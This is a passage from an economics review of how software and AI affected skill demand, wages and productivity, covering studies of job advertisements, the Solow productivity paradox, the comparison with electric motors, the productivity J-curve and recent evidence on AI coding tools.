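In the model, average earnings would have been 15 log points lower without the 48 technologies, and the skill premium would have been 4.0 log points lower. The premium rose by 23 log points between 1960 and 2000, so the technologies account for about 17 per cent of the increase. If, for example, college graduates earned 40 per cent more than high-school graduates in 1960, the rise would have taken that gap to 76 per cent by 2000, compared with 69 per cent without the technologies.

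Most of the benefit in the model is therefore a general rise in pay, with a modest extra gain for graduates. The effect on the premium was 5.2 percentage points among men and 2.7 among women.

Individual programs had different effects. Unix, an operating system that programmers and engineers used, slightly widened the pay gaps between more and less educated workers. Without it, people with postgraduate degrees would have earned about 1.2 per cent less, and people who hadn't finished high school only 0.3 per cent less.

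Microsoft Office had the opposite effect, slightly reducing the skill premium. Without Word, Excel and PowerPoint, people who hadn't finished high school would have earned 2.3 per cent less, high-school graduates 2.0 per cent less, and college graduates 1.8 per cent less. Office also helped women a little more than men. In the advertisements, most office programs appeared alongside fewer analytic tasks, while Excel and PowerPoint appeared alongside more interactive ones. Workers with less education were at less of a disadvantage in interactive tasks.

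The Office result is weaker than the others because employers rarely mentioned such common programs. Excel is mentioned only about 1,700 times in 4.2 million advertisements (0.04 per cent), though far more people must have used it. Employers may have named Excel when hiring a secretary but assumed that an accountant would know it. If so, the method would make Excel look less analytic than it was.

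Another study, by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, attributed 60 per cent of the rise in the skill premium between 1984 and 2003 to computers. Atalay and colleagues explain that their figure of 17 per cent is lower partly because they cover 48 named technologies rather than all computer use, and partly because errors in reading the advertisements weaken the links they measure. Their figure is probably too low for software as a whole. But even if the 60 per cent estimate is right, other causes account for a large part of the rise.

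### What employers ask for after adopting software

Online job advertisements let researchers follow the same employer before and after it adopts a program. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied more than eight million of them from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 for office and administrative jobs, such as secretaries and financial clerks. When a firm began asking for new software skills for a job, it also asked for more skills overall and added tasks that usually belong to finance, accounting, legal or management staff.

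Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. Employment in office jobs fell by about one percentage point where the use of office technology rose by one standard deviation. That is about one office job in 13, since these jobs make up roughly 13 per cent of American employment. Pay for college graduates in office jobs rose by more than 3 per cent, while pay for office workers without a degree showed no clear change.

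Pay also fell for workers outside these offices, by about 1 per cent for those with a college degree and 4 per cent for those without, perhaps because displaced office workers competed with them for jobs. Yet the share of the population in work rose by one percentage point, and women with college degrees got all of the extra jobs.

In *The Effect of Software Adoption on Skill Demand and Wage Inequality*, Contractor and Taska found a similar increase in requirements across more occupations in the 2010s. Each additional type of software made an employer 0.8 percentage points more likely to ask for analytic skills and 1.1 points more likely to ask for social skills. The rise in social skills doesn't fit the fall in interactive tasks that Atalay and colleagues found for 1960 to 2000. The difference may come from the newer software or from how the researchers classified words.

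Firms also advertised more jobs after adopting software. For jobs that used the software, Contractor and Taska report an increase of 20 per cent in one passage and 30 per cent in another. They report a 5 per cent increase for other jobs in the same firm. This supports the expansion view, although a firm may advertise a job to replace someone who has left.

They also modelled a 20 per cent fall in software prices, about the size of the fall in the 2010s, and found that the pay advantage of high-wage professional and technical occupations grew by 20 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the 4 log points that Atalay and colleagues found for four decades of new technology, even though the two studies measure different pay gaps. A more plausible result is that higher requirements widen pay gaps within an occupation, because they keep some workers out of the better-paid jobs that use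 software.

### Why the remaining tasks can pay more

Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) explain in *The Remainder Effect* why employers might want better workers after automating part of a job. Suppose a good budget analyst chooses assumptions that make each budget worth $440 more than an average analyst's. When a budget takes 40 hours, the good analyst is worth an extra $11 an hour. When a spreadsheet cuts the work to 22 hours, the same judgement is worth an extra $20 an hour, provided the firm wants the additional budgets.

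Bessen and colleagues use nineteenth-century weavers as their historical example. New weavers took about a year to learn the work, and their output per hour quadrupled in that time. As machines took over some of their tasks, each weaver looked after more looms, so a slow repair or a missed fault cost the mill more. The weavers' real pay rose substantially. Bessen and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fall in labour per yard of cloth to better work by the weavers and the rest to new inventions.

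Bessen and colleagues used online job advertisements to study firms that suddenly hired many software developers. These firms then asked for more technical, cognitive and social skills, whether or not a job required a degree and whether or not it was routine. They also offered higher pay to most groups of workers. Manual workers did less well, and there were signs that technology had displaced some of them.

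A worker's gain appears to depend partly on which firm they work for. *Firm Differences* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2021) found that firms' spending on their own software accounted for half or more of the tendency of skilled workers to cluster in high-paying firms. The link was stronger at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Two equally qualified accountants could therefore fare differently if only one of their employers had invested heavily in software.

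Danish evidence suggests that the gains don't reach everyone. In *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026) linked firms' large purchases of machinery to their job advertisements and staff records. Changes within occupations accounted for 14 to 39 per cent of the change in the skills firms wanted. After automating, firms raised their demand for soft skills, such as communication, by 8 percentage points in jobs for managers and professionals. They didn't clearly change what they asked of production workers, but they hired fewer and sent more on retraining courses. Because the study covers machinery, it is only indirect evidence about office software such as spreadsheets or databases.

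### How well these studies identify a cause

A growing firm may buy new software and hire better-qualified people for the same reason. Each study uses a different comparison to try to rule this out.

| Study | Comparison | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Atalay and colleagues | Advertisements in the same occupation, with and without a technology | Analytic jobs may attract technology |
| Dillender and Forsythe | Local areas whose earlier mix of jobs exposed them more or less to new office software | Areas with many offices may have changed for other reasons |
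| Contractor and Taska | Jobs before and after adoption, allowing for changes in the firm's other jobs | Software in one department may change the skills that another needs |
| Bessen and colleagues | Firms before and after a burst of developer hiring, against other firms | Firms may make other changes at the same time |
| Hellsten and colleagues | Firms that have automated, against firms that automate later | Firms may choose the moment to automate |

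Dillender and Forsythe predicted each area's software adoption from national trends and the area's earlier employment, so that a local boom wouldn't distort the result. Their main worry was that office work is concentrated in cities, so they repeated the analysis without the largest areas and got broadly similar results.

Contractor and Taska's method accounts for changes that affect a whole firm. If a firm gives its accountants new software, the skills it wants in its sales staff help show whether it was raising its standards everywhere. This works only if the accountants' software leaves the sales jobs unchanged. Desktop publishing wouldn't have met that condition, because it moved work from typesetters to designers.

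The studies have different weaknesses but agree that at least some employers ask for more skills after they adopt new technology, which makes the finding fairly convincing. But all of them depend heavily on job advertisements, and employers also change the skills they list when the economy changes. Several studies cover the recovery from a deep recession. Bessen and colleagues allowed for the state of the job market in their 2021 paper, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

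### When the routine tasks were the hard ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that inflation-adjusted pay moved in opposite directions for accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, so the routine-task account suggests that computers should have affected them similarly.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Compiling inventories, computing prices |
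| Tasks left to people | Solving problems that need specialised knowledge | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

(The fall in accounting clerks is steeper than in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts, which come from a different survey and cover different years.)

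Autor and Thompson's explanation is that software took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's. They assume that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse, and that each worker has to do every task left in a job after automation. Suppose only 40 of 100 people can do a job's hardest tasks, so only those 40 can do the job. If software takes over those tasks and 80 of the 100 can do the rest, employers have more candidates, so employment rises and pay falls.

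When software takes over the easy tasks in a clerk's job, the clerk spends more time on work that few people can do, so each hour is worth more. Removing the hard tasks has the opposite effect. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes the accounting clerk's job as having become more selective and better paid, and the inventory clerk's as easier to enter but less well paid.

Removing easy tasks narrows entry if some clerks used to do mainly those tasks, or if employers add new and harder ones. The removal alone doesn't obviously narrow entry, because anyone who could do the hard tasks before can still do them.

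To test the theory on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by scoring the words in each task description. A word suggests expertise if it is rare in ordinary English and usually comes from one field, such as engineering or plumbing. The measure scores managers too low because their tasks have vague descriptions, such as "improve efficiency". But it predicts pay well, even after allowing for education. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and about 31 log points more in 2018. The reward for expertise nearly doubled while the skill premium was also rising.

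They then compared official lists of tasks from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks with similar meanings and counting the rest as removed or added. For a given number of tasks, a rise in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 1.8 per cent higher pay and 5 per cent lower employment. But when an occupation's list of tasks grew by 10 per cent, its pay rose by about 3 per cent and its employment by 14 per cent.

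These tendencies are clear, but the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

The task lists also show directly which tasks disappeared, though they reflect every cause of change, not just software. Routine tasks made up 50 per cent of the 1977 list, 66 per cent of the tasks that had disappeared by 2018, and 17 per cent of the new ones. More than three-quarters of the new tasks were abstract, a category that includes analysis and management. This pattern fits the routine-task account well.

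The result changes when Autor and Thompson weight each occupation by the number of people in it. Of the removed tasks, 46 per cent were then routine and 44 per cent abstract, so the typical worker lost almost as much abstract work as routine work. Some of these tasks may have been wrongly counted as removed. For file clerks, the method counted entering data on a keypunch as a lost task and entering data into a computer as a new one, although many people would call that the same task with a better tool.

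Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, and the results predicted actual changes in expertise and pay well. Pay tended to fall where the routine tasks had been the hardest part of the job and to rise where they had been the easiest. This helps explain why occupations with a lot of routine work lost jobs but didn't consistently lose pay. In some occupations, removing the routine work also meant removing the expert work.

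Other explanations could account for what happened to the two kinds of clerk. Autor and Thompson accept that businesses may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each could do more, rather than because fewer people were qualified. The number of inventory clerks may have grown partly because shops and warehouses handled more goods. The results for 303 occupations are better evidence than the comparison of two, but they don't rule out weak demand for particular services as a cause.

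### The people who lost their jobs

Average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an office employs five clerks at $12 an hour and five at $16, an average of $14. If software replaces the five lower-paid clerks, the average rises to $16, although the remaining clerks earn the same as before. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who holds a job from changes in pay for the same kind of worker. Both seemed to matter, but the data were too imprecise to show how much each did.

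In a 2023 study summarised by Contractor and Taska, Braxton and Taska measured technological change in each occupation by the share of job advertisements that asked for computer or software skills. People who lost jobs in occupations with a lot of this change earned less afterwards, possibly because they no longer qualified for new jobs in their old occupation. For example, a drafter who had never used design software might have had to leave drafting. Higher requirements may therefore raise pay for people who already meet them while reducing the value of other people's experience.

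This loss can affect highly skilled workers too. Autor and Thompson cite research by Kogan and colleagues in which new technology reduced the value of existing expertise, particularly among older and better-paid workers. The skill premium can't show this because it compares the average college graduate with the average high-school graduate. It could rise while many experienced college graduates lost income, as long as others gained more.

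To find out who gained, researchers would need to follow individual workers, including those who left, and record their tasks before and after their employers adopted new software. Denmark's registers already track people's jobs, education and retraining. Adding software purchases and a regular survey of tasks would supply most of the missing data. A large company with many similar offices could produce even better evidence by introducing a program to them in random order and comparing the offices that had it with those still waiting.

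The most useful comparison would be between programs that save similar amounts of routine work, where one takes over the easiest part of a job and the other takes over the hardest. If only the amount of routine work matters, pay should change by about the same amount in both cases. If Autor and Thompson are right, pay should rise where the program takes over the easy tasks, but where it takes over the hard ones, pay should fall and more newcomers should enter the job.

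The same records could show why the number of accounting clerks fell. If too few people could do the remaining work, clerks who stayed should have received raises, and employers should have struggled to fill vacancies. If businesses needed fewer clerks, vacancies should have been rare and easy to fill, and most of the rise in average pay should have come from lower-paid clerks leaving.

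## How long the gains took to reach firms and national statistics

General Motors' engineers took up FORTRAN within months, but national productivity figures showed little sign of gains from computers until the mid-1990s. American labour productivity grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 and by only 1.1 per cent a year afterwards, although businesses were buying far more computing power. Growth in total factor productivity, which allows for capital as well as labour, slowed from 1.9 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports these figures and a slowdown in most other industrial countries.

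The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987 (the date given in Reed College's *Case of the Day*), "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox and offered four main explanations: computers were still a small part of the economy, the statistics missed their benefits, firms wasted much of the money they spent on computers, or the gains would come later.

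### Too few computers to matter

Brynjolfsson (1991), in *The Productivity of Information Technology*, roughly estimated how much growth to expect from the technology. The country's stock of information technology was worth about 10 per cent of a year's output. If that stock earned a return of 20 per cent a year, more than most other capital, it would have raised output by 2 per cent. But firms had built it up over about 30 years, so it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points to growth in an average year, too little to detect in the turbulent 1970s.

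*Growth accounting* is a more careful version of this estimate. Economists multiply the growth of each input by the share of income it earns, add up the results, and treat any remaining output growth as growth in total factor productivity. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites Daniel Sichel's figures for 1987 to 1993:

| | Growth per year | Share of income | Contribution to output growth |
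|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 17% | 0.9% | 0.15 points |
| Software | 15% | 0.7% | 0.11 points |

Software grew very fast but added only about a tenth of a percentage point to economic growth, because so little of the country's income went to it. The method assumes that computers earn the same return as other capital. Triplett reports that when two economists assumed much higher returns, the estimated contribution of computer equipment rose only from about 0.2 percentage points to 0.3 or 0.4.

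This convincingly explains why computers didn't speed up growth before the 1990s. It doesn't explain why total factor productivity almost stopped growing, and David thought this remained unsolved.

### Errors in the statistics

If statisticians overstate inflation, they understate output and therefore productivity. In the 1990s an official commission found that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David tested whether an error of that size could explain the productivity slowdown. In his figures, which adjust for the quality of labour and capital, total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04 per cent from 1966 to 1989. Adding the full 1.1 points to the later period still leaves growth below the earlier rate. The correction also narrows the gap only if the error began around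 1966, and the commission had no evidence that it did.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown in labour productivity is that the economy had moved towards industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance. These industries' share of private output rose from about 50 per cent in the early post-war decades to about 60 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s. David calculated that this shift could explain no more than about 12 per cent of the slowdown.

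Triplett argued that productivity growth depends on the rate at which new products appear, not the number, in response to the common view that the statistics must be missing a flood of them. The range in the average American supermarket quadrupled from 2,200 products in 1948 to 9,000 in 1972, then only doubled to 19,000 by 1994. David replied that shops also drop old products, so these totals understate how many new ones appear. On his rough estimate, new products rose from 9 per cent of a supermarket's range in 1975 to 46 per cent in 1992. That could have made the error in the price indexes worse, though David suspected that the average new product was also less of an improvement than before.

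RAND adds that GDP largely omits the value of free digital services such as search engines. The omission may matter a lot for recent figures, but these services came too late to explain a productivity slowdown that began in the 1970s.

### Wasted money

Some economists thought computers weren't very productive. Stephen Roach calculated that output per production worker rose by 16.9 per cent between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6 per cent, even though offices had bought most of the computers. Brynjolfsson objected that this comparison can mislead. If a scheduling program lets a firm replace two lorry drivers with one clerk and keep the same output, the firm becomes more productive, but its output per information worker falls.

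Anecdotal evidence of waste was plentiful. Triplett cites a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42 per cent of their information technology projects. Users also had to unlearn old commands with each new version of a program, and firms rarely recorded the cost of that time. David thought personal computers had made the problem worse. In the 1970s, suppliers had begun to sell machines for single jobs, such as word processing. General-purpose computers replaced them in the 1980s, and their software changed so often that people had little chance to develop efficient routines.

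Computers can also help one firm at another's expense. If a bank uses faster trading software to take profits from slower traders, the bank gains but the country doesn't. Nobody has measured how much of the spending went on waste or this kind of rivalry, so it's hard to say how much of the paradox they explain.

### The comparison with electric motors

In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David argued that the productivity gains from computers were delayed, as they had been with the electric motors that replaced steam engines in American factories. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but factories took about four decades to get half of their mechanical power from electricity.

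| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in American manufacturing |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why the first electric motors raised productivity so little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners adopted *group drive*, in which an electric motor turned a section of shafting for several machines. They could do this in an old building, but it left most of the old layout in place.

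The larger gains came from *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, factory buildings could be lighter and have a single floor. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and repair one department without stopping the rest. But an owner whose steam-powered factory still worked had little reason to pull it down, and electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

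After three decades of growing by less than 1 per cent a year, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright think the surge came from electricity combined with a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to organise labour better.

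David argued that computers in the late 1980s had reached about the same stage as electric motors at the start of the twentieth century. Computers supplied 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990. He expected productivity to revive but didn't think it was certain. The revival began about five years after his article, whereas factories had waited 15 years after reaching a similar stage in 1904.

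Triplett thought the comparison was poor because computing had fallen in price at least a thousand times as much as electricity over their first four decades. Firms kept their steam engines for years but threw out mechanical calculators almost at once. On this view, firms computerise their most valuable tasks first, so later uses are worth less and there is no reason to expect a delayed surge in productivity. David replied with estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993, and that of electricity by 7.0 per cent a year between 1899 and 1948. But he also calculated that electricity prices fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, the period he considered most comparable. That supports Triplett's point about prices. His argument is weaker where firms must reorganise before they can put computers to valuable use, because lower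 prices don't make reorganising easier.

### Returns that grew over several years

If reorganisation caused the delay, firms should gain more from their computers as time passes. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. According to the paper's 2000 draft, they took each firm's output growth, subtracted the part that ordinary capital and labour would account for, and checked whether the remainder was larger at firms whose stock of computers had grown faster. They did this for changes over one year and then over longer periods.

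Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. So a computer that costs $1,000 a year to own would add about $1,000 a year to output at first, and up to $5,000 once the firm had adapted. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the increase to firms' heavy spending on new procedures, training and reporting lines, which company accounts didn't record as investment. If those changes cost several times as much as the computer, the return on the combined spending could have been ordinary.

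One draft paper describes a wholesaler that installed a computerised stock system and then changed how it handled its goods. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter. Total stock hardly fell because the firm used the savings to carry more products, so a study of inventory size alone would have missed the benefit.

The measured returns may have grown for other reasons. Errors in counting a firm's computers distort a one-year change more than a seven-year change, which would make the short-term returns look too small. Some of the gains may have come at competitors' expense. Still, the result is good evidence that studies covering only a year or two tend to underestimate software's effect.

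### Buying a system and switching it on

Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, found a way to separate the effects of business systems from the tendency of well-run firms to buy them. They used one large supplier's sales records, which covered 623 large American firms between 1998 and 2005. The records showed when each firm bought a system and when it started using it, which could be years later. Performance should already be better at the time of purchase if success leads firms to buy software, but should improve only after the firm starts using the software if the software causes the improvement.

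For enterprise resource planning systems, which link a firm's departments through a single database, Aral and colleagues found that better performance was linked to using the systems but not to buying them. They concluded that the systems caused the improvement. By contrast, performance was already better when firms bought programs for managing suppliers and customers, which they usually added later. Aral and colleagues think that firms that did well with the first system went on to buy more, so software contributed to their success, which then contributed to further purchases.

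This is a better test than comparing firms with and without the software, but it isn't conclusive. A badly managed firm might buy a system and never get it working. The firms that reach the starting date would then be better managed on average than buyers as a whole, which could produce part of the result.

Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of broadband equipment, took more than four years to get a planning system fully running. It decided to get one in 1992, bought it in December 1994, began installing it in July 1995, and had the whole system running in January 1997. Aral and colleagues cite a study of another manufacturer whose deliveries got worse immediately after it adopted such a system, then improved considerably after several months.

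### Faster machines in valve factories

A study of a single industry can show where the gains come from. For *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2006) visited five American factories that make valves for pipes, then surveyed 212 such plants by telephone. The plants' most important machines cut metal under computer control. Newer versions can make more kinds of cut, so workers spend less time moving parts between machines. One plant needed seven machines to make a typical product in 1980 and two in 2002.

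Bartel and colleagues asked each plant how long its main product took to make in 1997 and 2002. They report that, on average, machine set-up time fell by 68 per cent, running time by 37 per cent and inspection time by 33 per cent. Their later calculations treat the first two figures as log points rather than percentages, so the typical falls were probably nearer 49, 31 and 28 per cent.

Plants that bought better equipment gained more. Among plants that reduced the number of machines they used for their main product, setup time typically fell by about a third and running time by about a fifth. Each technology improved only the stage it was meant for. Automatic sensors, for example, shortened inspection but not setup. If good management had been the cause, all the stages should have improved. However, the plants that bought the equipment may have been the ones with the most to gain from it.

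Quick setup makes small orders cheaper, and valve plants with new machines tended to move from catalogue products to custom ones. They also wanted more programming and problem-solving skills from machine operators, and employed fewer other production workers per machine. *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009) reports almost identical effects on efficiency in Britain.

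The industry was slow to adopt computer-controlled machines even though the savings were large. About a quarter of the plants surveyed had one by 1980, and nearly 90 per cent by 2002. The true spread was probably slower, because the survey left out plants that had closed. Owners may have waited because the machines kept improving, or because adapting their buildings and staff would have been expensive.

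### The acceleration after 1995

National productivity growth did not improve until the mid-1990s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, describes 1995 to 2004 as a productivity boom and puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly half the boom's rate. After nine years, output per hour is about 14 per cent higher with annual growth of 3 per cent than with 1.5 per cent. Spending on information technology rose from about $3,500 per worker in 1994 to $8,000 in 2005, according to CIO's *IT investments that matter*.

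Growth accounting attributes much of the acceleration to information technology. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, credited it with about two-thirds of a rise of roughly one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, later covered the slowdown as well. Their figures, in percentage points a year, are roughly these:

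| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Part due to information technology | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In these figures, information technology accounts for about half of the acceleration and a little more than half of the slowdown. But the bottom row includes both the rapid productivity growth of the companies that made computers and chips and the benefits to firms that used them. The economist Robert Gordon argued at the time that nearly all the improvement was in making computers, and that there was little evidence of faster productivity growth among their users. Growth accounting can't fully settle this, because it assumes a normal return on computers instead of measuring what they added to output.

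*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared American manufacturing industries that had invested heavily in information technology with those that hadn't. Outside computer-making, the heavy investors showed only limited signs of faster productivity growth, and none after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was because output fell and employment fell even more.

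This result counts against the expansion view, which predicts that cheaper production will increase sales, and against the idea that computers were rapidly making factories more productive. The study covers only manufacturing, though, so it doesn't measure gains in shops, warehouses or banks. The valve factories suggest one way to reconcile the evidence. A plant can halve its setup time and use the saving to make more varied products, but if official price statistics don't fully reflect the extra value to customers, measured output barely changes.

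### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains the late appearance of gains by both delay and mismeasurement. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and organise its data. These are investments that cost money now and pay off later, but national accounts mostly leave them out. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing, and its growth is overstated when the investments start to pay off.

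Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each producing one unit of ordinary output a year. For three years, 10 of them stop producing it and instead redesign procedures for a new technology. Their work creates an asset worth 30 units. Once they return to ordinary production, the asset earns 20 per cent a year, or 6 units.

| | Before | Years 1 to 3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers producing ordinary output | 100 | 90 | 100 |
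| Workers redesigning procedures | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Output including the redesign | 100 | 100 | 106 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by about 18 per cent. If statisticians count the redesign as output, productivity stays level for three years and then rises by 6 per cent. That rise is a return on earlier investment, so if they also counted the new procedures as capital, total factor productivity wouldn't grow at all. The official figures would show a slump and then a boom, although the economy had only saved and invested. In a real economy firms adopt at different times, so the dip is shallower and may just look like slow growth.

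Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 would be about 16 per cent above the official level if it included the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of this investment largely from firms' stock-market values, which also reflect market power and investors' enthusiasm, so the estimate could be much too high.

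The J-curve plausibly explains why growth might be slow at first, but people can also use it to excuse a technology that never raises productivity. Firms that waste money on reorganisation show the same initial dip as firms that spend it well. Researchers can distinguish them only by the later rise in productivity or by direct evidence that the new procedures work.

Economists disagree about whether such a rise has begun with AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the United States is entering the curve's "harvest phase". An early estimate in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth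 in recent years at about 2.5 per cent but attributes the apparent boom to the business cycle.

Federal Reserve researchers found that labour productivity had risen, while total factor productivity had hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic. Fortune (2026) compares this with the mid-1990s, when labour productivity also accelerated before total factor productivity. But the same pattern would appear if firms were merely buying a lot of equipment.

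Spending on AI can also raise GDP before anyone benefits from using it, because building a data centre counts towards GDP even if no one later puts it to good use. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, that data centres and similar investment accounted for about nine-tenths of the growth in American GDP between January and June 2025.

### Technology, prices and organisations

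Immature technology caused some of the delay. The computers of the 1980s often worked in isolation, and their software kept changing. AI has an advantage because most offices already have the computers, networks and digital records it needs. A firm can try a new model without replacing its building. Owners of steam-powered factories had to replace theirs to get the full benefit of electricity. But AI models change even faster than the software of the 1980s did, and each change can require firms to run new tests and retrain staff.

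Prices explain more of the delay for electricity than for computers. Quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 20 per cent or more a year for decades, so the expense of the machines can't explain why the benefits were still growing after five or seven years. Falling prices should help AI spread, but they reduce only what a project spends on computing.

The firm studies suggest that gains were delayed mainly because firms had to reorganise. Firms gained more as they had time to adapt, and planning systems helped only once they were in use. FORTRAN spread much faster than most software partly because an engineer could write a formula in it without changing anyone else's job. The average adoption lag in the newspaper job advertisements was about eight years.

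AI could shorten some of this work, since it can write the code that connects old systems, convert records and answer employees' questions. It is less clear whether it can help departments agree faster on who will do what, or persuade managers to trust a new procedure. Scientific-Atlanta had a working system four to five years after deciding to buy one, and installation took 18 months of that time. A tool that halved the installation time would have saved nine months, less than the time between the decision and the purchase.

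## Whether AI is following the same pattern

Computer programming is the best place to look for AI's early effects because programmers use AI so heavily. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) cites usage data from February 2025 in which computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of requests to the AI model Claude. Only 3.4 per cent of American workers are in those occupations.

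Programmers' tools have changed quickly. *Autocomplete*, which suggests code as a programmer types, became widely available in 2022. *Agents*, which edit files and run programs themselves, followed in 2025. Some agents work alongside the developer, and others work alone until they finish a task. A result for one kind of tool may not hold for the next, and none of the studies below extends past spring 2026.

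### A trial that developers didn't want to join

The best-known experiment tested AI tools that few people still use. METR (2026) reports that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI from early 2025, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, reports that this trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both margins of error include a slowdown.

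METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains why these figures are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too small. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the trial "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

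The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful, much as General Motors' voluntary switch to FORTRAN was. But developers might also insist on a tool that makes their work more pleasant without making it faster.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, and compared each new user's weekly output with that of a similarly active developer one year earlier. They used the earlier year for comparison because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately.

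GitHub's records cover several stages of a project. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes. A *pull request* is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the main program. A *release* is a numbered version for users. The table shows the percentage increase in each 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted the tool.

| | Autocomplete, 2022 | Agents working with the developer, 2025 | Agents working alone, 2025 | Sum |
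|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none counted | 30 |

Demirer and colleagues found increases of about 180 per cent in commits, 50 per cent in projects and 30 per cent in releases. FORTRAN at General Motors also saved a smaller percentage on the whole assignment than on coding, but the gap is wider with AI. However, General Motors measured the cost of the work, while Demirer and colleagues counted output per week without knowing how many hours people worked.

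The 180 per cent increase in commits is the sum of results for developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and different developers who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group increased its commits by that amount. If the 2025 group already used autocomplete, multiplying the effects would make more sense, and would give increases of about 230 per cent for commits and 33 per cent for releases.

The results are also averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90 per cent.

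The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI. Releases rose by 29 per cent among those who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1 per cent or less among those who adopted GitHub Copilot's agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

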